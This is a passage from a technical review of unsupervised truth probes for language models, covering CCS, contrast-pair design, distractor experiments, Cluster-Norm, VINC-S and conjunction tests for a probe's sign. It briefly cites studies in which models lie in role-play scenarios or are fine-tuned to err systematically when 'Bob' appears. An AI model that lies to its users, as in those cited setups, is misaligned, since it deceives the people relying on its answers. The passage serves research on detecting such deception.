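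It may seem odd that a probe on difference vectors could detect a word that both texts share. Side-wise centring offers a possible explanation, which Farquhar and colleagues do not test. Let $\delta_B$ be the average difference between the "positive" and "negative" texts when both end in "Banana", and $\delta_S$ the average when both end in "Shed". Each word appears in half the pairs, so centring subtracts $\tfrac12(\delta_B + \delta_S)$ and leaves

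$$+\tfrac12(\delta_B - \delta_S) \ \text{ for Banana}, \qquad -\tfrac12(\delta_B - \delta_S) \ \text{ for Shed}.$$

Suppose the answer word changes the activation by 5 along some direction before "Banana" and by 3 before "Shed". After centring, the differences are $+1$ and $-1$. If truth contributes only $\pm 0.6$, the inserted word is the more prominent factor. This only requires the answer word to have a slightly larger effect in one case than in the other, not a separate representation of "positive and Banana". Any shared property that affects how much the answer word changes the activation could do the same.

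### A speaker's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural change than adding "Banana". To each review, they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random as "positive" or "negative". CCS and the other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time CCS gave similar results from every seed. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and became similarly clear only when the text repeated Alice's opinion several times.

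The result has more than one explanation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the answer word. In the prompt, Alice was also an expert whose answers everyone copied. An ordinary writer would continue such a text with her answer, so the probe may have tracked the expected continuation. Under any of these explanations, the probe still fails to classify the reviews.

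In a further experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering some examples, but she never stated an opinion on the question being tested. She was right about every topic except companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on those texts, while accuracy on the other topics remained fairly high. Principal component analysis and clustering, however, were mostly right on both groups of texts.

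If a probe tracks Alice's answer here, a positive score indicates "true" on most topics but "false" on companies. This is the topic-dependent reversal $s \cdot \tau$ that none of the three pair designs could rule out. A linear probe can produce it if the model represents Alice's answer along a separate direction. Testing the probe on any number of labeled questions about animals or films would not reveal the reversal.

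Prompt wording also mattered when the prompt introduced no rival opinion. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Chinchilla was poor under a plain prompt and improved when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, whether or not it attributed these instructions to a professor. Differences in other models were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that irrelevant instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. But these instructions may be relevant, since they could change which standard of truth the model applies, or whether it evaluates the answer at all. Without labels, the experimenter still cannot tell which prompt elicits the model's own judgement.

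### Preceding text

Text before a statement can change whether the statement is true, so a good probe should respond to relevant context and ignore the rest. Schouten and colleagues tested this with sentence pairs in which a premise supports or contradicts the hypothesis that follows it. They measured how far a probe's output on the hypothesis moves when they add the premise. Then they replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence and divided the new movement by the original one, so a perfect probe would score 0.

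The table gives results for Llama-2-7b with contrast-consistent reflection, a variant of CCS that the study introduces because it trains more stably. Each row uses the layer with the highest accuracy.

| Dataset | Premises in training | Accuracy | Effect of random characters | Effect of unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | no | 63% | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| EntailmentBank | yes | 87% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
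| SNLI | no | 63% | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| SNLI | yes | 88% | 0.54 | 0.79 |

For probes trained without premises, meaningless text moved the output about as much as relevant text did. Training with premises reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Training with labels did not eliminate it either. On EntailmentBank, a logistic regression probe trained without premises was 93% accurate, yet its score for random characters was also 1.04, so the sensitivity to irrelevant text can't be due only to the CCS objective. The mere presence of a preceding sentence seems to move activations along the same directions that separate true from false.

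The SNLI figure of 63% without premises needs another explanation, because the hypotheses describe pictures that the model cannot see and has no basis for judging without a premise. The wording of SNLI hypotheses is known to reveal some of the labels, and this probe showed no sensitivity to premises, so it probably relied on the wording.

Schouten and colleagues also denied the premise by stating that it was incorrect. On EntailmentBank, with a probe trained on premises, a supporting premise raised the average output from 0.50 to 0.86, and denying the same premise brought it back to 0.54. On SNLI, where the premises describe pictures, the corresponding outputs were 0.51, 0.82 and 0.79. Denying the description made almost no difference, even though the model had no independent evidence that it was correct. A judgement that took the denial into account could not produce this result, but it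 could be explained by overlap in content between premise and hypothesis.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence that these directions represent truth. In Llama-2-13b, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises toward "false" along a probe's direction. This lowered the probability that the probe assigned to supported hypotheses by up to about ten percentage points and raised the probability it assigned to contradicted ones. The direction therefore affects how the model processes later sentences.

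### Two reversals at once

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* tests whether a CCS probe handles two kinds of reversal together, using the pairs described earlier, which add "Yes" and "No" to both a statement and its opposite. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probe's outputs for the statement, and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ those for its opposite. The contradiction index is

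$$CI = p^+\bar p^+ + p^-\bar p^-.$$

The score is 0 when the probe accepts one statement and firmly rejects the other, and it approaches 2 if the probe accepts all four texts. A probe that always outputs 0.5 scores $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, a useful baseline.

The study applied this test to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, probes reached 62.5% accuracy in 52% of layers and 75% accuracy in 28% of layers. In smaller models, the figures were 19% and 1.6%. Where accuracy was at least 75%, the median index was 0.410, only slightly better than the baseline of 0.5, so even fairly accurate probes often gave similar scores to opposite statements or weak scores to both.

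A low index rules out a probe that detects only the answer word, which would score 1. A probe that detects only "not" would score 0, so the index alone doesn't rule it out, although the CCS consistency loss penalises a probe that gives "Yes" and "No" the same confident output. A low index also doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because any opinion about the underlying claim reverses in the same way. This is especially relevant here because the pairs contrast harmful statements, such as stereotypes about groups of people, with safe ones, and the labels record harm rather than truth. A probe could do well by tracking which statements are socially acceptable.

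### Reading the diagnostics

An experimenter who has just trained a probe can look for mixed factors in three ways. Two of them need no labels.

The eigenvalues of the relative-consistency problem give a warning when several are similar, as on SNLI. If two stand out, as on COPA, the experimenter can examine the highest-scoring examples along each direction. A single prominent eigenvalue is harder to interpret than it seems. In the earlier example with truth of length 1 and sentiment of length 1.5, the two eigenvalues have equal signs and their sizes depend on the correlation between the factors:

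| Correlation of truth and sentiment | Larger eigenvalue relative to smaller | Cosine of leading direction with truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 0.54 |

The more closely truth and sentiment go together, the more the spectrum looks as if the pairs isolate one feature, even though the pairs become worse at separating the two. These figures are our own, and we assumed exact reversals without noise.

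Comparing probes from different random starts can also help show which factors remain mixed with truth. With "Banana" and "Shed", and with Alice's dislike of companies, CCS probes split into groups that followed different factors. The experimenter can find such groups without labels by checking how often pairs of probes agree. The most useful questions to label are then those on which the groups disagree, which in the company example would be the questions about companies. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would hide the split. Runs that agree can still all be wrong, as they were on BoolQ and with Alice's stated opinion.

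Testing the probe on another pair design uses labels but shows more about what the probe detects. The table gives the results we expect from the linear model or from the definition of each factor. It assumes that the experimenter sets the probe's sign on the first design where the factor predicts truth, and then keeps that sign.

| What the probe detects | Inserted "not" | Swapped predicate, affirmative | Swapped predicate, negated |
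|---|---|---|---|
| Statement truth | correct | correct | correct |
| Base truth | chance | correct | reversed |
| Word association | chance | mostly correct | mostly reversed |
| $t_G + t_P$, equal lengths | correct | correct | chance |
| $t_G + t_P$, longer $t_P$ | correct | correct | reversed |

Vicidomini's AUCs of 0.981 and 0.079 match the last two columns for base truth, word association, and a mixture with a longer $t_P$. Pairs with an inserted "not" would distinguish the mixture from the other two, but distinguishing base truth from word association requires statements whose words suggest the wrong answer.

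Keeping the sign fixed across datasets is essential. CCS evaluations usually choose the better sign on each dataset, which would turn Vicidomini's AUC of 0.079 on negated statements into 0.921 and make a complete failure to transfer look like a success.

### What accuracies of 87 to 100% rule out

A defender of CCS can reply that the method often works. On five of Schouten and Bloem's nine datasets, with activations from the answer token of Llama-2-7b, it averaged between 87% and 100%, with a standard deviation between random starts of less than one percentage point. The distractors in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments were artificial, and CCS had no trouble with the same movie reviews without the distractors.

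These accuracies rule out many alternatives. If a probe follows some other factor exactly and is right on 99% of statements about cities, that factor must agree with truth on 99% of them. Sentiment doesn't agree that often, nor does an arbitrary property such as the length of a city's name. The 100% accuracy on numerical comparisons is even stronger evidence, because word association is unlikely to indicate which of two numbers is larger. The results also show that a truth-related direction can be prominent enough to find without labels, at least for simple and uncontroversial statements.

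They do not rule out factors that agree with truth throughout the dataset. For cities, one such factor is how often a city and a country occur together. For movie reviews, the correct answer is the sentiment of the review, so a probe that compares the answer word with the tone of the text would score well without any general representation of truth. An accuracy of 87% also allows for a factor that gives the wrong answer on one review in eight. A direction that mixes truth with something else can reach 100% as long as truth is the larger part, as in the example where any direction within 34 degrees of $t_G$ was always right.

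Performance on other data provides better evidence. CCS probes trained on simple statements classified 73% of the role-play responses correctly, so they detect something that extends beyond the training topics. But most of the lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, and a probe might detect the reason instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues therefore looked separately at replies where the model had a reason to lie but was honest. CCS classified 77% of them correctly, with a standard deviation of 22 points. There were only six such replies, so a single one changes the accuracy by almost 17 points.

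## Designing pairs that separate truth from other factors

No pair can change statement truth alone, because statement truth is the product of base truth and polarity, $\tau = b \cdot p$. A dataset can still separate the three signs if, for each sign, it includes pairs that keep that sign fixed and change the other two. CCS datasets lack truth-preserving pairs, whose two statements have the same truth value but differ in polarity and base truth.

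### Writing every kind of pair without the answers

CCS is meant to work without known truth values. A writer can construct a truth-preserving pair under this constraint if the two predicates are complementary, meaning that exactly one of them applies in every case, as with "odd" and "even" for whole numbers. Let $n$ be a number the writer has never seen, such as the trillionth decimal digit of π, and let $u$ be $+1$ if $n$ is odd and $-1$ if $n$ is even.

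| Sentence | Polarity $p$ | Base truth $b$ | Statement truth $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ is odd | $+1$ | $u$ | $u$ |
| $n$ is not odd | $-1$ | $u$ | $-u$ |
| $n$ is even | $+1$ | $-u$ | $-u$ |
| $n$ is not even | $-1$ | $-u$ | $u$ |

The writer doesn't know $u$ but knows which sentences have the same truth value. "$n$ is odd" matches "$n$ is not even", and "$n$ is not odd" matches "$n$ is even". Of the six pairs these four sentences form, two differ only by "not", two differ only in the predicate, and two have the same truth value.

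For CCS, much of the benefit comes from requiring the probe's output to reverse in both of the first two kinds of pair. Adding "not" reverses the output of a probe for $s \cdot p$, where $s$ is a shared property of the question, but this probe gives the same output on "$n$ is odd" and "$n$ is even". A probe for base truth does not reverse on the pairs with "not". Among the three signs and their products with shared properties, only $\tau$ and $s \cdot \tau$ reverse in both kinds of pair.

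An exactly consistent probe then also gives both statements in a truth-preserving pair the same output, because two reversals lead from "$n$ is odd" to "$n$ is not even". If the probe is only roughly consistent, these pairs add a useful constraint, which an experimenter could impose by using the squared difference of the two outputs as their loss. Sparse shift autoencoders need these pairs in any case, because the method doesn't require any particular factor to reverse.

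Logical rewrites can also preserve truth. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) produces equivalent versions of reasoning problems using double negation and De Morgan's laws, by which "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B". *LOGicalThought* (2025) prompts a model to rewrite a hypothesis with one negation, which flips its label, or two, which preserve it. Double negation works for almost any statement, but it never changes base truth. It would expose a probe that only detects the word "not", but not a probe for $s \cdot p$, where $p$ is now the product of both polarities. Complementary predicates are more useful because they do change base truth.

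No published experiment appears to have trained a probe on all three kinds of pair written without the answers.

### Where complementary predicates run out

Few everyday predicates are complementary. Lukewarm soup, for example, is neither hot nor cold. Even "hot" and "not hot" may not be complementary for soup that is borderline hot.

When a predicate has many alternatives, its only complement may be a reworded negation. The complement of "in France" is "in a country other than France", and a model may represent "other than" the same way as "not". This is also a concern, though a milder one, for odd and even, since a model could represent "odd" as "not even". Swapping the predicate would then also change polarity inside the model.

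Mathematics is a good source of reliable complements. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), on turning formal mathematics into ordinary language, treats "even" and "odd" as negations of each other by definition. It suggests checking such pairs against the formal definitions, but leaves this to future work. It also warns that the scope of a negation can be ambiguous. "It is not the case that $n$ is odd and $n$ is prime" can deny the whole conjunction or only its first half. For $n = 9$, the first reading is true and the second is false, so it is unclear whether the sentence forms a contrast pair with "9 is odd and 9 is prime".

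Yoon and colleagues ran into similar problems when they built their negated questions. They excluded conjunctions and questions where the scope of the negation was unclear, then checked each negated version separately for grammar, ambiguity and scope. They also guarded against counting a second correct answer to the original question as an answer to the negated one.

A correct negation is of little use if the model can't process it, but the model's answers can be a misleading test of whether it can. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared supervised probes with the answers of six open-weight models, before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. The probes decoded the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several models didn't reflect this information until after the additional training. Poor answers are therefore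 not enough reason to leave negated sentences out. However, Laubrock's probes learned from labels and read the activation at the end of a prompt for a judgement, so an unsupervised probe on bare statements could do worse.

### Analysing the four sentences together

With all four sentences available, we can do more than pool the pairs. For each number, take

$$h = \tfrac14\big[\phi(\text{odd}) - \phi(\text{not odd}) - \phi(\text{even}) + \phi(\text{not even})\big],$$

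where $\phi(\text{odd})$ is the activation of "$n$ is odd", and so on. In our linear model of activations, topic, polarity and base truth all cancel, leaving $h = u\,t_G$. Real activations may also contain a constant term for asserting oddness rather than evenness, and subtracting the average of $h$ over all numbers removes it.

This combination also cancels every effect of the form $s \cdot p$, including the one we suggested for "Banana" and "Shed". It would cancel an association between a particular subject and the word "odd" too, as long as adding "not" doesn't change the association, because the association enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

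Agreement with a quoted speaker does not cancel. If Alice thinks that $n$ is odd, she agrees with "$n$ is odd" and "$n$ is not even" and disagrees with the other two, which is the same pattern as truth. Imbalance is also still a problem, because subtracting the average of $h$ weakens the truth signal just as side-wise centring does. Choosing the numbers at random avoids this, since about half of them are odd.

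The nearest experiment is the one by Schouten and Bloem with four statements per city. They added up the activations of the four statements about each city and looked for directions along which this sum varied much less than the individual activations. This amounts to using all six pairs, because for any four vectors

$$\sum_{i<j}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = 4\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_i x_i\Big\|^2.$$

The three directions recovered for statement truth, base truth and polarity also separated the signs on cities held out from the analysis. The signs can therefore be separated in a real model when the data contain every kind of pair.

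The linear model explains why the order of these directions doesn't identify truth. For each city, the squared differences of the six pairs add up to

$$16\left(t_G t_G^\top + t_P t_P^\top + q q^\top\right),$$

where $q$ is the polarity direction. The formula treats the signs alike, so their order depends on the lengths of the three vectors and on how much topics vary along them. A better way to recognise statement truth is to compare kinds of pair. Scores along its direction should differ within pairs that insert "not" or swap the predicate and should hardly differ within truth-preserving pairs. That check requires no answers.

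In the cities experiment, Schouten and Bloem defined the four types by whether the country was correct, so all statements of one type have the same truth value. Centring each type on its own mean would therefore remove truth completely. In the odd/even design, the wording defines the type. "$n$ is odd" is true for some numbers and false for others, so the same centring leaves truth in place.

### Varying the wording

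Combining these pairs doesn't control for wording, such as length, word order or style. One remedy is to write each statement in several ways and require the probe to give all versions the same score. Belrose and colleagues built this into VINC-S, a method they developed at EleutherAI, a research group. VINC-S chooses the direction $w$ that maximises

$$w^\top\left[\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right]w.$$

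The four matrices respectively reward scores that vary widely, agree across rewordings, reverse under negation, and, if some labels are available, separate true from false. The best direction is an eigenvector of the combined matrix, so training doesn't depend on a random start.

EleutherAI tested the method on twelve models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions in truthful contexts, then tested how well they ranked statements about harder questions in Bob's contexts. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the difference of means between true and false statements and 0.611 for an equal mix of variance and negation consistency. Including negation consistency lowered performance, and the best settings all left it out and kept the variance term. EleutherAI concluded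 that agreement across rewordings "might be slightly useful" and that the empirical side of the project was largely unsuccessful. The training activations also came from a token position not used in the models' fine-tuning, so the results may understate the method's performance.

A rewording normally keeps polarity, base truth and statement truth the same. Requiring equal scores across rewordings can therefore rule out a probe that responds to style, but not one that tracks base truth or $s \cdot p$, which may partly explain the small gain. However, "$n$ is not even" is also a rewording of "$n$ is odd", and it changes both polarity and base truth. Adding such sentences to the rewordings would make the same term much stricter. This change is our suggestion, and VINC-S could include it without new mathematics.

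Statements can also be reworded more heavily than in a typical paraphrase. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests representations of truth on statements with increasingly severe typos and on statements rearranged into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. This rearrangement keeps a statement's meaning but makes it unlike almost anything in the model's training data. Both kinds of edit are easy to automate without knowing whether the statement is true.

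### Removing shared factors by clustering

An experimenter who can't write new pairs can try to remove distracting factors from the activations. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) average the two activations of each pair and group pairs whose averages are similar. They then centre and rescale each side of the pairs separately within each group, instead of over the whole dataset.

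Our earlier example with "Banana" and "Shed" shows why this can work. Ordinary centring left an effect of $+1$ for one word and $-1$ for the other. If the groups match the two words, centring within each group removes the answer word's full effect and leaves only the truth signal of $\pm 0.6$.

Laurito and colleagues repeated that experiment with Mistral-7B and random distracting words, fitting each probe 50 times.

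| Method | Ordinary centring | Centring within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% |
| First principal component of differences | 51% | 81% |

Supervised logistic regression reached 94%, so a considerable gap remains. The evaluation was fairly strict, because the test data received only ordinary centring and the probe could not use the clusters. The method also helped on average across six models.

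They also tried to reproduce, in three different models, the finding described earlier that some CCS probes follow Alice's wrong answers about companies. Ordinary CCS was highly accurate in all three, so the original result may be specific to Chinchilla or to details of the set-up.

The method removes part of the variance of truth when a shared factor correlates with truth. Suppose Alice states an opinion on each question and the clusters separate the questions by her opinion. Within a cluster, agreement with Alice always goes with the same answer word, so centring removes it. But if she is right 90% of the time, 90% of the questions in each cluster have the same correct answer. By our earlier calculation, centring then leaves only 36% of the variance of truth.

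In the extreme case, the clusters match the answers and centring removes truth entirely. Laurito and colleagues argue that averaging the two members of a pair hides truth from the clustering. Averaging hides statement truth, but in the linear model the average still contains base truth, along $t_P$. With film reviews, both texts also contain the review and therefore its sentiment, which is the answer. The rise to 77% suggests that the clusters did not largely follow the answers in their experiment, but they could in a dataset whose answers form clearer groups. Laurito and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't remove factors that change the strength of the truth signal, and doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

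### Which end is true

Even if these steps produce a direction that follows truth, its sign is still unknown, and adding more pairs cannot determine it. We know only whether the two statements in each pair agree or disagree in truth value, and that stays the same if we swap "true" and "false" everywhere.

Burns and colleagues proposed a conjunction test that breaks this symmetry. A conjunction of two statements from opposite sides is false, so the side it falls on is the false one. They also noted that the disjunction, "A or B", falls on the true side, but they did not try either test. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

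The test depends on how well a probe handles compound sentences. *CCS on compound sentences*, a report of about 500 evaluations, combined answers to questions from TruthfulQA. With Llama 3 70B, probes trained on simple statements were right on 76% of simple statements, 75% of conjunctions and 61% of disjunctions. Random probes scored 55% on disjunctions. Supervised probes reached about 97% on all three, so the activations contained the information needed to classify them. The report attributes the poor results on disjunctions to the ambiguity of "or", which can include or exclude the case where both parts are true.

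An accuracy of 75% could be enough to find the sign. Suppose a probe is right on 75% of simple statements and 75% of conjunctions, with independent errors. If it puts two statements on opposite sides, both are true with probability $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$, so their conjunction is false 81% of the time. The probe then puts the conjunction on the false side about 66% of the time, and a majority vote over a hundred conjunctions would almost always give the correct sign.

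Errors may not be independent, however. If the word "and" pushes every compound sentence towards one side, the vote will reflect that push instead of logic. A safer version would compare three sets of conjunctions: two statements from the first side, two from the second, and one from each. The mixed conjunctions should resemble those made from two false statements. A constant effect of "and" would shift all three sets equally, so it cannot affect the comparison.

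*CCS on compound sentences* also proposes adding $[p(A \text{ and } B) - p(A)\,p(B)]^2$ to the loss, which would break the symmetry during training. The product $p(A)\,p(B)$ is the correct probability of "A and B" only when the two statements are independent. For "$n$ is odd" and "$n$ is even", each with probability 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the correct probability is 0 because both can't be true.

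If people can check even a few statements, labels are simpler. VINC-S and Vicidomini's method both use them to set the sign.

### Why the name has to come from outside

Finding out which direction represents truth is harder than finding its sign. Proposition 2 of Joshi and colleagues shows that concepts can be recovered up to order and scale, where the scale may be negative. A better proof could not show which concept is truth, because the theorem uses only the distribution of the difference vectors, and that distribution is the same whether we call the first concept "common opinion" and the second "truth" or the reverse.

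Knowing how we made each pair helps us identify which factor is statement truth, because the different kinds of pair distinguish it from polarity (whether the statement is negated) and base truth (whether the statement without the negation is true). Conjunctions can rule out some probes that the pairs cannot. For example, a probe might reverse true and false for statements about companies but not for statements about animals. Whether or not it also reverses them for conjunctions that combine the two topics, its answers will break the rules of logic for some combination of truth values.

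A probe can obey all the rules for "not" and "and" without tracking the facts. The rules require only that it label each basic statement true or false and that its labels for compound statements follow from these. For $m$ logically independent statements, all $2^m$ ways of labeling them are consistent, and only one matches the facts. A probe that tracks a model's representation of what Alice believes, or of what most people believe, could pass every such test if that representation is coherent.

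In practice, there seems to be more than one truth-like direction. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger describes accurate, low-loss probes that are mutually orthogonal. He warns that it could be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. He also found a direction whose removal leaves no linear information about truth, but CCS does not find that direction.

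An experimenter can choose among such directions by labelling questions that the directions classify differently, such as those about common misconceptions. The chosen direction must then also work on questions that nobody can check, and current methods are unreliable at this. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised methods and methods that generalise from easy questions to hard ones against three realistic difficulties. No technique performed reliably well on all three.

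### How much the writer has to know

Vicidomini distinguishes three places where human knowledge can enter: writing the pairs, estimating the direction, and setting the sign and scoring the result. The second step can do without labels even if the first does not. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations of pair $i$, and let $s_i = \pm1$ record which statement came first. The principal directions depend only on

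$$\sum_i (s_i d_i)(s_i d_i)^\top = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

because $s_i^2 = 1$. Exchanging the true and false statements in any number of pairs therefore has no effect. This holds for uncentred differences. Centring subtracts their mean, which does depend on the order.

Writing the pairs always takes some knowledge. How serious a problem this is depends on the kind of knowledge that the writer uses.

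| Pairs | What the writer must know |
|---|---|
| Answered question or inserted "not" | that the negation reverses the whole statement |
| Odd/even, all three kinds | that exactly one predicate applies |
| Reworded statements | that both versions mean the same |
| City in a correct or an incorrect country | the correct country |
| Different topics, same truth value | that the two statements have the same truth value |

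The first three designs require knowledge of language or definitions, while the last two require facts, so only the first three can be used for questions that nobody can answer. These three determine how the statements about a single question relate to each other, but not how different questions relate. Linking $m$ questions with pairs that cross topics takes $m - 1$ facts, and setting the sign takes one more, which is as much information as labeling every question.

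Labels can also enter less obviously, through the choice of prompt or layer. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on very few pairs, they used the prompt on which each model's own answers were most accurate. Vicidomini chose the layer with the highest AUC on the training data. Both choices are reasonable in research, but they require labels.

### A checklist for judging a pair set

1. Does exactly one statement in every contrast pair have to be true? Look for words such as "some", unclear scope, borderline cases and unlisted alternatives.
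2. Does polarity or base truth change whenever truth changes? If so, look for a second kind of pair that separates them.
3. Does the set contain truth-preserving pairs, and do these change more than the wording?
4. How often is each answer correct, both overall and within each topic or cluster?
5. Which other factors reverse within the pairs, such as sentiment or agreement with a speaker, and how often do they coincide with truth?
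6. Do all versions of one question stay on the same side of the split between training and test data?
7. Did the experimenters test the probe on new topics and on another kind of pair without choosing its sign again?
8. What did the writers need to know, and did labels influence the balance of the data or the choice of prompt, layer or sign?
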